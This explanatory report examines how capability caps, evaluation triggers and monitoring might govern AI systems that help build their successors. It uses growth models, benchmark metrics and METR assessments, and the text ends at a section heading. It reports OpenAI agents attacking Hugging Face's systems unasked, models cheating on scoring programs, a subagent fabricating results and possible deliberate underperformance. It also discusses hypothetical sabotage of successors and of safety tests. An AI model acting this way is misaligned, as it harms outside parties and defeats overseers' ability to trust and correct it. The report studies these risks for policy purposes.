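# Capability caps and evaluation triggers for AI systems that improve AI

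## What an automated improvement loop is, and what can be limited

An automated improvement loop is a cycle in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of making more capable AI systems, which then do more of that work. This is also called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three of the leading developers, all indicated during 2026 that they had not reached full recursive self-improvement. But partial loops are ordinary practice at the big AI companies, and in 2026 companies and then politicians began to argue about whether anyone should limit them.

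That argument confuses monitoring a loop with limiting it, which are separate in practice. Monitoring means measuring what goes into the loop and what comes out, while limiting means requiring someone to slow down or stop if a certain result occurs. A capability cap is a limit on how capable a model may be, how much capability one cycle may add, or how capable a model may be if it is used to build the next one. An evaluation trigger is a condition that makes a test compulsory, such as a date, an amount of computing power or an accident.

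### One cycle

Suppose a company wants to improve on its current model. Someone proposes a change, such as a new way to filter the training data, and someone writes the code for it. The code runs as an experiment, usually on a small model because a full-size trial would cost too much. Someone then judges the result and decides whether to keep the change. When enough changes have been kept, the company combines them in a long and expensive training run that produces the successor. One of the successor's first jobs may be to work on the next round of proposals, code and experiments, which closes the loop. The company can use the successor this way before any customer has seen it, which people in the field call internal deployment.

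AI has taken over some of these steps much faster than others. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's June 2026 essay about its own work, *When AI builds itself*. According to the essay, Anthropic's Claude models accounted for more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic thinks this figure is an underestimate, because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from automatic generators rather than people. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

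Models have also become much better at running experiments towards a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so these figures are useful for comparing models but not for estimating the speed-up of real training runs.

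People are still better than models at proposing what to try next, though it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had taken a detour, and showed models the session up to that point. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better next step. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of the previous November. But these moments were picked because the human had gone wrong. On another 127, where the human's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The second result seems the better guide to whether Claude could replace a good researcher's judgement, and it suggests that Claude could not do so as of spring 2026.

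Judging the result is probably the most important step in the loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 research papers and found throughout that a loop is only as good as its evaluator, meaning whatever supplies the signal that one version is better than another. Models that train on their own output improve where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and get worse elsewhere. Models that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judge. The survey therefore mainly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also rewrites the standard. A limit on a loop also needs a fixed standard, because otherwise "more capable" could mean something different in each cycle.

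### Three degrees

At the lowest degree of automation, AI assists people, as when a programmer asks a chatbot for a function and pastes in the answer. At the middle degree, AI does most of the work, while people choose the problems, supervise and decide what to keep. At the highest degree, AI builds its successor alone.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument about that last case in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design even better ones. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

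Chen and colleagues have a similar ladder, based on the narrower question of who validates each improvement. A human is "in the loop" when a person reviews every change, and "on the loop" when the validation signal is automatic but people audit the outcomes and control deployment. The loop is "closed" when nobody reviews anything. Nearly all the work they surveyed falls in the "on the loop" category. They warn that this describes the published literature, and that outsiders learn about practice inside the leading companies only from what those companies choose to release.

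The degree of automation matters for policy because companies define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Some count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that works towards that goal fully autonomously, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. A rule against recursive self-improvement would ban this practice under the broad definition, but would not yet affect anyone under the narrow one.

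By late 2026 the leading companies were in the middle degree, though this varied considerably by task. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development (the figure for August). According to the Los Angeles Times, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, still under human supervision. The same month OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to company figures in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) overtook Anthropic's human staff in total hours worked in March 2026, but spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer. People were still supervising the work, but waiting for them slowed it down, which gives any company in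 a race a reason to cut supervision back.

All of these numbers come from the companies themselves. The main outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI's own help. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR says the company removed a majority of the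 evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the support for its conclusions on trust.

### The five parts of a rule

Any rule on a loop has to specify five things: the quantity to measure, the limit on that quantity, what triggers a measurement, what happens when a result exceeds the limit, and who enforces the rule. The following invented rule includes all five, with arbitrary numbers.

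> Before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one, a state inspectorate measures the model's time horizon on a secret set of AI research tasks. If the time horizon is more than double that of the last cleared model, the developer may not use the new model for this purpose until the inspectorate has examined its safeguards and cleared it.

| Part | In the invented rule | What happens without it |
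| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity measured | Time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time | The two sides argue over what "more capable" means |
| Limit | Double the horizon of the last cleared model | The inspectorate collects numbers that oblige nobody to act |
| Trigger | The developer's plan to use a new model in building the next | The developer picks a convenient moment for the test, or never gets round to it |
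| Response | The model does no work on successors until the inspectorate clears it | A breach costs nothing, or a halt has no way of ending |
| Enforcer | The state inspectorate | The developer marks its own work |

Suppose the last cleared model had a horizon of 20 hours, so the limit for the next is 40. A new model at 36 hours can start work immediately, while one at 44 hours must wait. Each cleared model raises the limit for the next, so three cycles at the permitted maximum would take the horizon from 20 hours to 40, then 80, then 160, without giving the inspectorate grounds to object. This kind of cap limits the increase from one model to the next, but not how high the horizon can eventually go. To limit that, lawmakers could write a cap such as "no model with a horizon above 100 hours may work on its successors", but they would have to justify the figure of 100.

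"Trigger" has more than one meaning in this debate. Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates; here the trigger is the finding that starts the pause. In the invented rule, the trigger starts the test, and a separate threshold, the doubling, starts the halt. The distinction matters because a strict threshold is of little use if the developer can decide when, or whether, to run the test.

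### Four policies

A government, or a company writing rules for itself, can leave the loop alone, monitor it, monitor it and limit it, or forbid it.

If automated improvement is left unrestricted, each developer decides how far to take it and what to report. Among the company heads in the Los Angeles Times account, Elon Musk sounds the most comfortable with that. He said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on xAI's Grok models, and that full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027.

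At least one company, Anthropic, has already had monitoring without a limit, which METR carried out for a few weeks. The assessors measured the pace, found that it had roughly doubled and published a warning that it could rise further, but they had no power to halt anything. Such monitoring can still change what happens, since staff, investors and legislators read the results, but the loop itself continues as before.

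A cap that nobody monitors does not work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased, with training runs that finished between July and October 2026. An inspector who looked only at products on sale would have missed all of them. In a comparison with arms control, Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many innocent uses, and that whoever continues while others stop could take the lead. A developer's word is a weak substitute for inspection even when nobody is hiding anything, because honest people with the same data can disagree about whether a model is over the line. A cap therefore needs someone other than the developer to interpret the measurements. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's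 Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A ban on the loop appeals to people who think no safe version is available. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called building towards autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. A ban is a cap set at zero, so it still raises problems of measurement. Someone must decide which degree of automation it covers and inspect the companies to see whether they comply.

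### How the question reached politics

In its June essay, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. It expected to do so itself if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not consider this a genuine call to slow down and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In this debate, pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier capability without stopping it permanently.

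Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then try to reach terms with authoritarian states. In terms of the four policies, his first step is monitoring and his second adds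 a limit. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with it. By the end of November, the debate had shifted to the wording of rules. Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

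## The argument against leaving a loop unmonitored

People who want automated improvement loops monitored or limited often cite a single fear, that AI will "run away". This fear is easier to test when split into five premises.

1. An automated improvement loop can speed itself up.
2. When it does, people have less time to test each model.
3. A flawed model that helps build its successor can pass the flaw on, or sabotage the work.
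4. Some of the resulting harms cannot be undone.
5. Without monitoring, outsiders would not notice in time.

Rejecting one of these premises does not require rejecting the others. For example, someone who rejects premise 1 may still accept premise 3, because a slow loop can pass on a flaw just as a fast one can. Researchers have put most of their effort into premise 1, while premises 3 and 4 still rest more on argument than on measurement.

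### The growth model

Consider the extreme case in which AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Let A stand for capability, measured by how efficiently the AI runs, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. After a doubling, the larger research force speeds progress up, but the easiest ideas have gone, which slows it down. A common model gives each effect an exponent:

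> proportional growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

Here k is a constant. The exponent a measures the gain from more research effort. Twice as many researchers make progress 2^a times as fast. It would be 1 if researchers never hindered one another, but it is usually lower because they duplicate work. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, a team of the same size makes progress 2^b times as slowly. The economist Charles Jones built the original model in 1995 to explain economic growth, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how researchers have adapted it to AI.

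Whether the loop speeds up depends only on the difference between a and b. If a − b is +0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and if it is −0.2, each takes 1.15 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 0.87 years in the first case and 1.15 years in the second.

| | a − b = +0.2 | a − b = −0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
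| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 48 months |
| First ten doublings together | about 6 years | about 20 years |

The two loops look fairly similar for the first couple of years and would be hard to tell apart with noisy data. By the eleventh doubling, one is 16 times as fast as the other.

Taken literally, the accelerating loop completes infinitely many doublings in under eight years. Nobody expects that, and Forethought gives one reason. Each pass through a real loop takes time to run the experiments and train the successor. If that time cannot shrink towards zero, growth can be very fast but cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however large the gain from each pass.

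A loop can speed up even while ideas get harder to find. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the results double its efficiency, so the same chips can now run two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and the loop is speeding up, but if it takes eight, they need four months and the loop is slowing down. The loop accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice the work of the one before. Davidson cited data on image-recognition software that put it very slightly on the accelerating side, but he called the data noisy and warned that the result might not carry over to other kinds of AI.

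Bottlenecks matter in this model because they lower *a*. If a company runs ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, it has no extra computing power for experiments, so many of the researchers will be waiting for results and adding more will help little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A shortage of human judgement, good data or chips for the final run can have a similar effect.

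Uneven progress is another bottleneck. Suppose the cost of training splits equally between two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. However often AI halves the cost of that step, the total can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which the loop speeds up until the step AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost. So a − b can change sign, and a loop that accelerates this year may stall the next.

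Davidson considered the need for experiments the best objection to the prospect of a runaway loop, though not a decisive one. Large numbers of AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and learn more from each result. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little or no retraining, such as better tools and prompts. Nobody knows how much these methods would help, because nobody has ever measured what happens when a scientific field gets many times more thinking but no more equipment.

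### The evidence against a runaway loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback would have to be for a loop to keep accelerating with no extra staff or chips. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They concluded that each additional ECI point must make AI research 15% more productive. At past rates, 15% more research effort makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds about one ECI point, so the productivity gain from each point is enough to produce the next.

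Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% for each point a model's score rises. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimate the gain. Engineering is also only part of research, so the true figure may be well below 9%.

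But the break-even point is uncertain too. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, and the same paper lists another estimate of ten times. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers break-even to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. This suggests that research effort has been growing faster than the calculation allows for, which would raise the break-even point. The loop is probably below break-even, but not by a margin anyone should rely on.

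A loop below break-even still speeds up progress, and it can be fast and harmful without being self-sustaining. At 9%, one extra ECI point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.3 more, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4 points including the first. In the long run, each addition of staff or chips would therefore produce more than twice the gain it would without AI's help.

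Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is much more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that feedback would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than current data imply for the loop to sustain itself, let alone run away. He added that diminishing returns should make each gain in capability produce a smaller speed-up than the one before.

Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could reach the same success rate on coding tasks of about three hours. Naam accepts that the kinds of task differ, and the models do too, but a gap this large suggests that benchmarks overstate AI's ability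 to do research. He also points to an Anthropic chart in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

By contrast, the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The two estimates were published in the same month but differ by a factor of three to six, probably in large part because companies publish so little about what AI adds to their research.

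In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) explains why the feedback might stay weak even as models improve. For the loop to run away, models must keep producing better models, each model must yield bigger gains than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. Lambert expects friction to break all three conditions. AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, but people don't always find a model with a lower error more useful. The best human researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill. He therefore expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential in hindsight. He still predicts "socially destabilizing" change within a few years, so his view gives little support to leaving the loop unmonitored.

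In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the skill that Lambert thinks is missing. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of credit for running the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answers, and the reviewers knew the questions extremely well, so the test avoided two common problems.

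The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas. They then tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both runs ended with less than half the model budget spent, and one agent declared itself finished seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

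Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that poor software caused them. But the test covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that a runaway loop is imminent, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the results. A bigger problem, which they raise themselves, is that AI might speed up its own development without ever writing a good open-ended paper, if enough of the useful work consists of engineering and well-defined problems.

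### Replies to that evidence

All of this evidence is about systems from 2026 or earlier. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they plan to repeat the experiment with newer ones. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is an average over 16 ECI points. They think the value of each point is rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If so, the latest points are worth more than the average. METR's estimate that AI itself accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration also suggests that the loop is strengthening.

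*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later essay on Noahpinion, quotes a more specific reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later OpenAI announced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, because persistence and wide knowledge can unlock many easy gains, and he expects a similarly sudden jump there.

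The argument depends on how much of AI research a computer can check. A program can verify a formal proof or test whether training code runs faster, so a model can practise on millions of such problems and learn from every mistake. But nobody has a program that can determine whether a research question was worth asking or when to abandon an approach, and this is where Kirgis and colleagues' agents went wrong. Patel's analogy looks strong for work that a program can check but weak for these judgments. Nobody has yet measured how much faster AI could develop through the checkable work alone.

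Expert opinion gives premise 1 a little more weight. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed the previous year said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 of them rated it a "severe and urgent" risk. However, saying that something could happen is a weak claim. There is now good evidence that AI speeds up its own development, but the claim that it could do so without further help from people or additional chips is unproven and hard to rule out.

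### Less time to test each model

Suppose outside testers need ten weeks to examine a model, and a developer produces a new one every six months. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the developer can produce a model every three months, and the testers will barely finish one before the next arrives. If the developer keeps its old schedule instead, each model will be twice as far ahead of the last one examined. Either way, people have half as much testing time for the same amount of progress. This would be true even if the loop never became a runaway one, or if the speed-up came entirely from buying more chips.

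One objection is that AI can speed up testing too, and there is some evidence that it can. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, automated reviewers raised many of the problems that human experts later found, although they graded the papers more leniently. Forethought argues that a loop would probably speed up capabilities development more than safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's understanding of what is happening. That is plausible, since a company can automate benchmark scoring more easily than a decision by its board or a legislature. But the claim does not rest on measurements, and a developer could change the balance by giving more of its AI labour to testing.

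Davidson warned that progress might accelerate just as dangerous new abilities appear and the methods that kept earlier models safe stop working. People could then learn little about the current model from a test done in the previous cycle.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite whatever testing OpenAI had done beforehand, which shows that existing checks can miss serious behaviour even at the current pace. Shorter testing would presumably miss more of it. But the incident does not show that haste was the cause, and a slower company with the same tests might have had the same accident.

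### Flaws that pass to a successor

A model that helps build its successor may write or filter the training data, score the successor's answers during training, write the training code, or help design the tests used to decide whether the successor is safe. An error in any of these tasks can end up in the new model. For example, if a model has learned to prefer answers that merely look correct and then scores its successor's answers, the successor learns the same preference. Chen and colleagues found a simple version of this problem in self-rewarding models, which exploit their own judge.

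Sabotage differs because it requires a model that works against its developers on purpose. Such a model might leave a weakness in the safety tests, or adjust the training data so that its successor shares its aims. Forethought raises the possibility that one such model could deliberately corrupt every model after it. This is dangerous because each corrupted successor would help build and test the next model, so the people checking the work would depend more and more on tools that compromised models made.

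There is little direct evidence of sabotage of this sort. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed their agents' logs and code and found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. They did find five cases in which a subordinate agent made up or misreported a result. The supervising agent caught all five, but it had explicit instructions to double-check that work. This is mildly encouraging about ordinary errors and suggests that checking is worthwhile. The review provides little evidence about a more capable model trying to avoid detection, or about checks in a company where AI writes most of the code.

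The Hugging Face incident shows that a group of agents can pursue a harmful course of action that nobody assigned to them, as sabotage would require. But the agents were breaking into computers, not building a successor, so the incident does not show that any model has passed on a flaw or tried to influence a later model. It is also not evidence that a loop can accelerate itself.

A model can pass a flaw on to its successor even if building that successor takes two years, although people then have longer to find the flaw. This can also happen without full automation, since a model that writes code under supervision already has an opportunity to pass the flaw on.

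### Harms that cannot be undone

Many failures inside a loop are reversible. If a developer finds that a new model has inherited a fault, it can delete the model, go back to an earlier version and train again. The developer loses time and money, but outsiders need not be harmed.

This stops being true once the effects leave the company. A developer cannot recall a model that someone has stolen and copied, make people forget instructions for a weapon, or reverse deaths. Shifts of power may also be hard to reverse. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid technological change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions, and that small gaps in skill between companies or countries could turn into large gaps in power.

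A fast loop makes such harms more likely to arrive without warning. When capability rises gradually, a moderately capable model causes moderate damage, and people adapt before a more capable one appears. Forethought argues that larger jumps between releases would remove that chance to learn. The Hugging Face attack could be a useful warning if people have time to act on it.

It is fairly clear that some harms from AI could be permanent, but much less clear how likely an automated improvement loop is to cause one. No loop has done so far, so past data are little help to anyone who relies on premise 4 in weighing that risk.

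### Whether outsiders would notice

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why outsiders can't reliably spot a dangerous loop by watching benchmark scores for a sudden rise. It defines a reproduction number for a loop, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each small gain in research ability leads to further gains larger than itself, and below 1 the effect dies away. Just above 1, the acceleration is so gradual that it looks like ordinary progress. A company with huge numbers of chips can also advance very quickly with a reproduction number below 1.

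So Naam's observation that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating is weaker evidence than it seems, and a burst of rapid progress would not be conclusive either. Estimating the number requires knowing how much each model adds to research, how much of that help carries over to its successor, and how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. The length of a cycle is not part of the number, but it affects how soon any acceleration becomes visible. Most of this information is internal to the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI models for research, which their own calculation needs.

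Burtsev also shows that several weak loops can combine into a strong one. Companies copy one another's methods, share software and hire one another's staff, so an advance at one can speed up research at the others and eventually feed back to the first. In his model, the industry can be above 1 while every company is below 1. Nobody has fitted the model to real companies, but if it is roughly right, an inspector who examined each company separately could clear all of them and miss the industry's acceleration.

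Outsiders do learn some of what happens inside AI companies. Companies publish figures such as the ones Naam used, and Hugging Face had every reason to notice an attack on its own systems. But a loop that is speeding up has no victim outside the company, as a break-in does, and neither does a flaw that one unreleased model passes to another. The incident therefore suggests that outsiders can learn about failures that harm someone outside the company, after they happen, but it offers little reassurance about failures that stay inside.

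The measurements are fairly ordinary. Davidson told Anthropic's staff in 2023 that AI companies should track the pace of software progress, test whether models can complete hard research tasks alone, and use surveys and controlled trials to measure how much AI helps their employees. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a test that uses records operators already keep, such as power use and benchmark scores, to see whether improvement is growing more than proportionally with capability.

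### What justifies monitoring and what justifies a cap

The case for monitoring requires only premise 5 and a serious possibility that premise 1 or premise 3 is true, which is an easy standard to meet. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly Google DeepMind researchers, note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that nobody knows when friction will start to slow automated AI research, and they call tracking it "a relatively modest measure" with potentially large benefits. Sceptics such as Naam, who asks for better data, also have reason to support monitoring, because the case against a runaway loop will go out of date unless someone keeps measuring.

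A cap needs a stronger justification, because it can delay useful work and might let Chinese developers catch up. Its supporters need to show that watching the loop and responding when something goes wrong would not be enough. They need premise 2 because people with plenty of time could investigate each warning and act on it. They also need premise 4, at least to justify a cap that stops a loop before any harm has occurred, because if every harm were repairable, people could let the loop run and repair the damage afterward.

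Supporters must also say where the danger comes from, because the answer affects which rule makes sense. Premise 1 supports a limit on how much capability each cycle adds. Even a loop that never becomes self-sustaining could double the pace of development and improve models faster than testers can keep up. Premise 3 is a poor basis for such a limit, because a flaw can pass between two models of almost equal capability. The natural remedy for that is to inspect each model before it works on its successor, however small the gain in capability.

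Premise 4 is the hardest to support with evidence, and reasonable people will disagree about how much delay it justifies. A cap that takes effect only when the measured feedback reaches a stated strength would narrow that disagreement. If Naam and Lambert are right, the feedback will not reach that strength soon, and the cap will require little of developers beyond measuring it.

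## Measuring how much capability a loop adds

A cap has to be set on some metric, and there are several candidates. A benchmark index or a time horizon measures how capable a model is, while effective compute measures what went into making it. The share of research done by AI and the productivity reported by staff describe how much AI is helping people. A rule on automated improvement loops would ideally limit AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up in AI progress that comes from AI's own help. But measuring that requires estimating how fast progress would have been without the help.

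### Benchmark indexes

Any single benchmark eventually becomes too easy to tell new models apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark will be roughly

> score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

and finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

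On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 scores 50% and a model at 150 scores 88%. A model at 160 scores 98.2% and one at 170 scores 99.8%, a difference small enough that a few mistakes in the answer key could hide it. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks, and whoever picks them has some influence over the result.

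The index also has no natural zero, so "twice as capable" is meaningless on this scale, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A cap could instead limit how many points a model gains over its predecessor, or how many points are gained per year. That limit is consistent only if a point near 170 represents as much progress as a point near 130, which depends on assumptions about how difficult the newer benchmarks are.

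Another weakness of benchmarks is that most of their tasks have answers a program can check. Epoch AI found that progress had clearly accelerated on several measures of capability, but warned that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. This is a serious problem for measuring a loop, because research depends on judgement that no program can check.

The acceleration that Epoch AI measured seems to have begun in 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models at that time could do little research, so the acceleration was presumably due mostly to people. A sudden rise in an index is therefore not by itself evidence of a loop, and a cap on the yearly rise would also apply to a breakthrough made with little help from AI.

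### The time horizon

METR's time horizon has more natural units. METR finds out how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the horizon is the task length at which this curve falls to a chosen success rate, usually 50%. Doubling a horizon has a clear meaning, which is why the invented rule in the first section used a horizon.

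A model's measured horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A law that capped horizons at two hours would need to name a success rate, because this model is over the cap at 50% and under it at 80%. METR's uncertainty range also extended above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. Long tasks are slow and expensive to collect, since adding a 40-hour task requires a person to do a week's skilled work on it. The measurement therefore becomes less reliable as models improve, which is when a cap would most depend on it.

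Cheating is an even bigger problem. In June 2026 METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. If a law capped time horizons at 24 hours, the model would be well within the limit on the lowest figure and at more than ten times the limit on the highest.

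There are reasonable arguments for different ways of scoring a run in which the model cheated. METR could count it as a failure because the model did not do the work, but that understates the model's ability if it could have done the task without cheating. Counting the run as a success credits the model with an ability it never showed. Leaving the run out changes the mix of tasks, since models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest.

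Under a cap, the way cheated runs are scored also affects developers' incentives. If they count as failures, a model that cheats often gets a lower horizon and can stay under a limit that an equally capable honest model would exceed. Its developer would then have less reason to train it not to cheat. So lawmakers would need to set the scoring rule before anyone runs the test, and probably treat frequent cheating as a reason to withhold clearance, whatever the horizon. They would also have to account for models that deliberately underperform.

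### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Effective compute adjusts this number for better algorithms. If a new method needs a third as many calculations to reach the same performance, a training run of 10^26 calculations with that method counts as 3 × 10^26. Researchers usually estimate the adjustment by training small models with the old and new methods and comparing how many calculations each needs to reach the same performance.

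A developer can estimate effective compute before it trains a model, but it can run benchmarks only once the model exists. However, the adjustment for algorithmic progress is uncertain, and the errors compound. Cunningham and colleagues cited two estimates of that progress, threefold and tenfold a year, which amount to 9-fold and 100-fold after two years. If a rule allowed effective compute to grow 20-fold over two years, a company that bought no new chips would be well within the limit on the lower estimate and at five times the limit on the higher one.

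A method can also help large models more than small ones, so the small trial runs may give the wrong adjustment. Some improvements, such as better software for running a model as an agent, never show up in training.

A limit on unadjusted compute would be easier to check, but it could miss the main effect of a loop. METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an inspector who counted only chips and calculations would not have detected it.

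### The share of research that AI does

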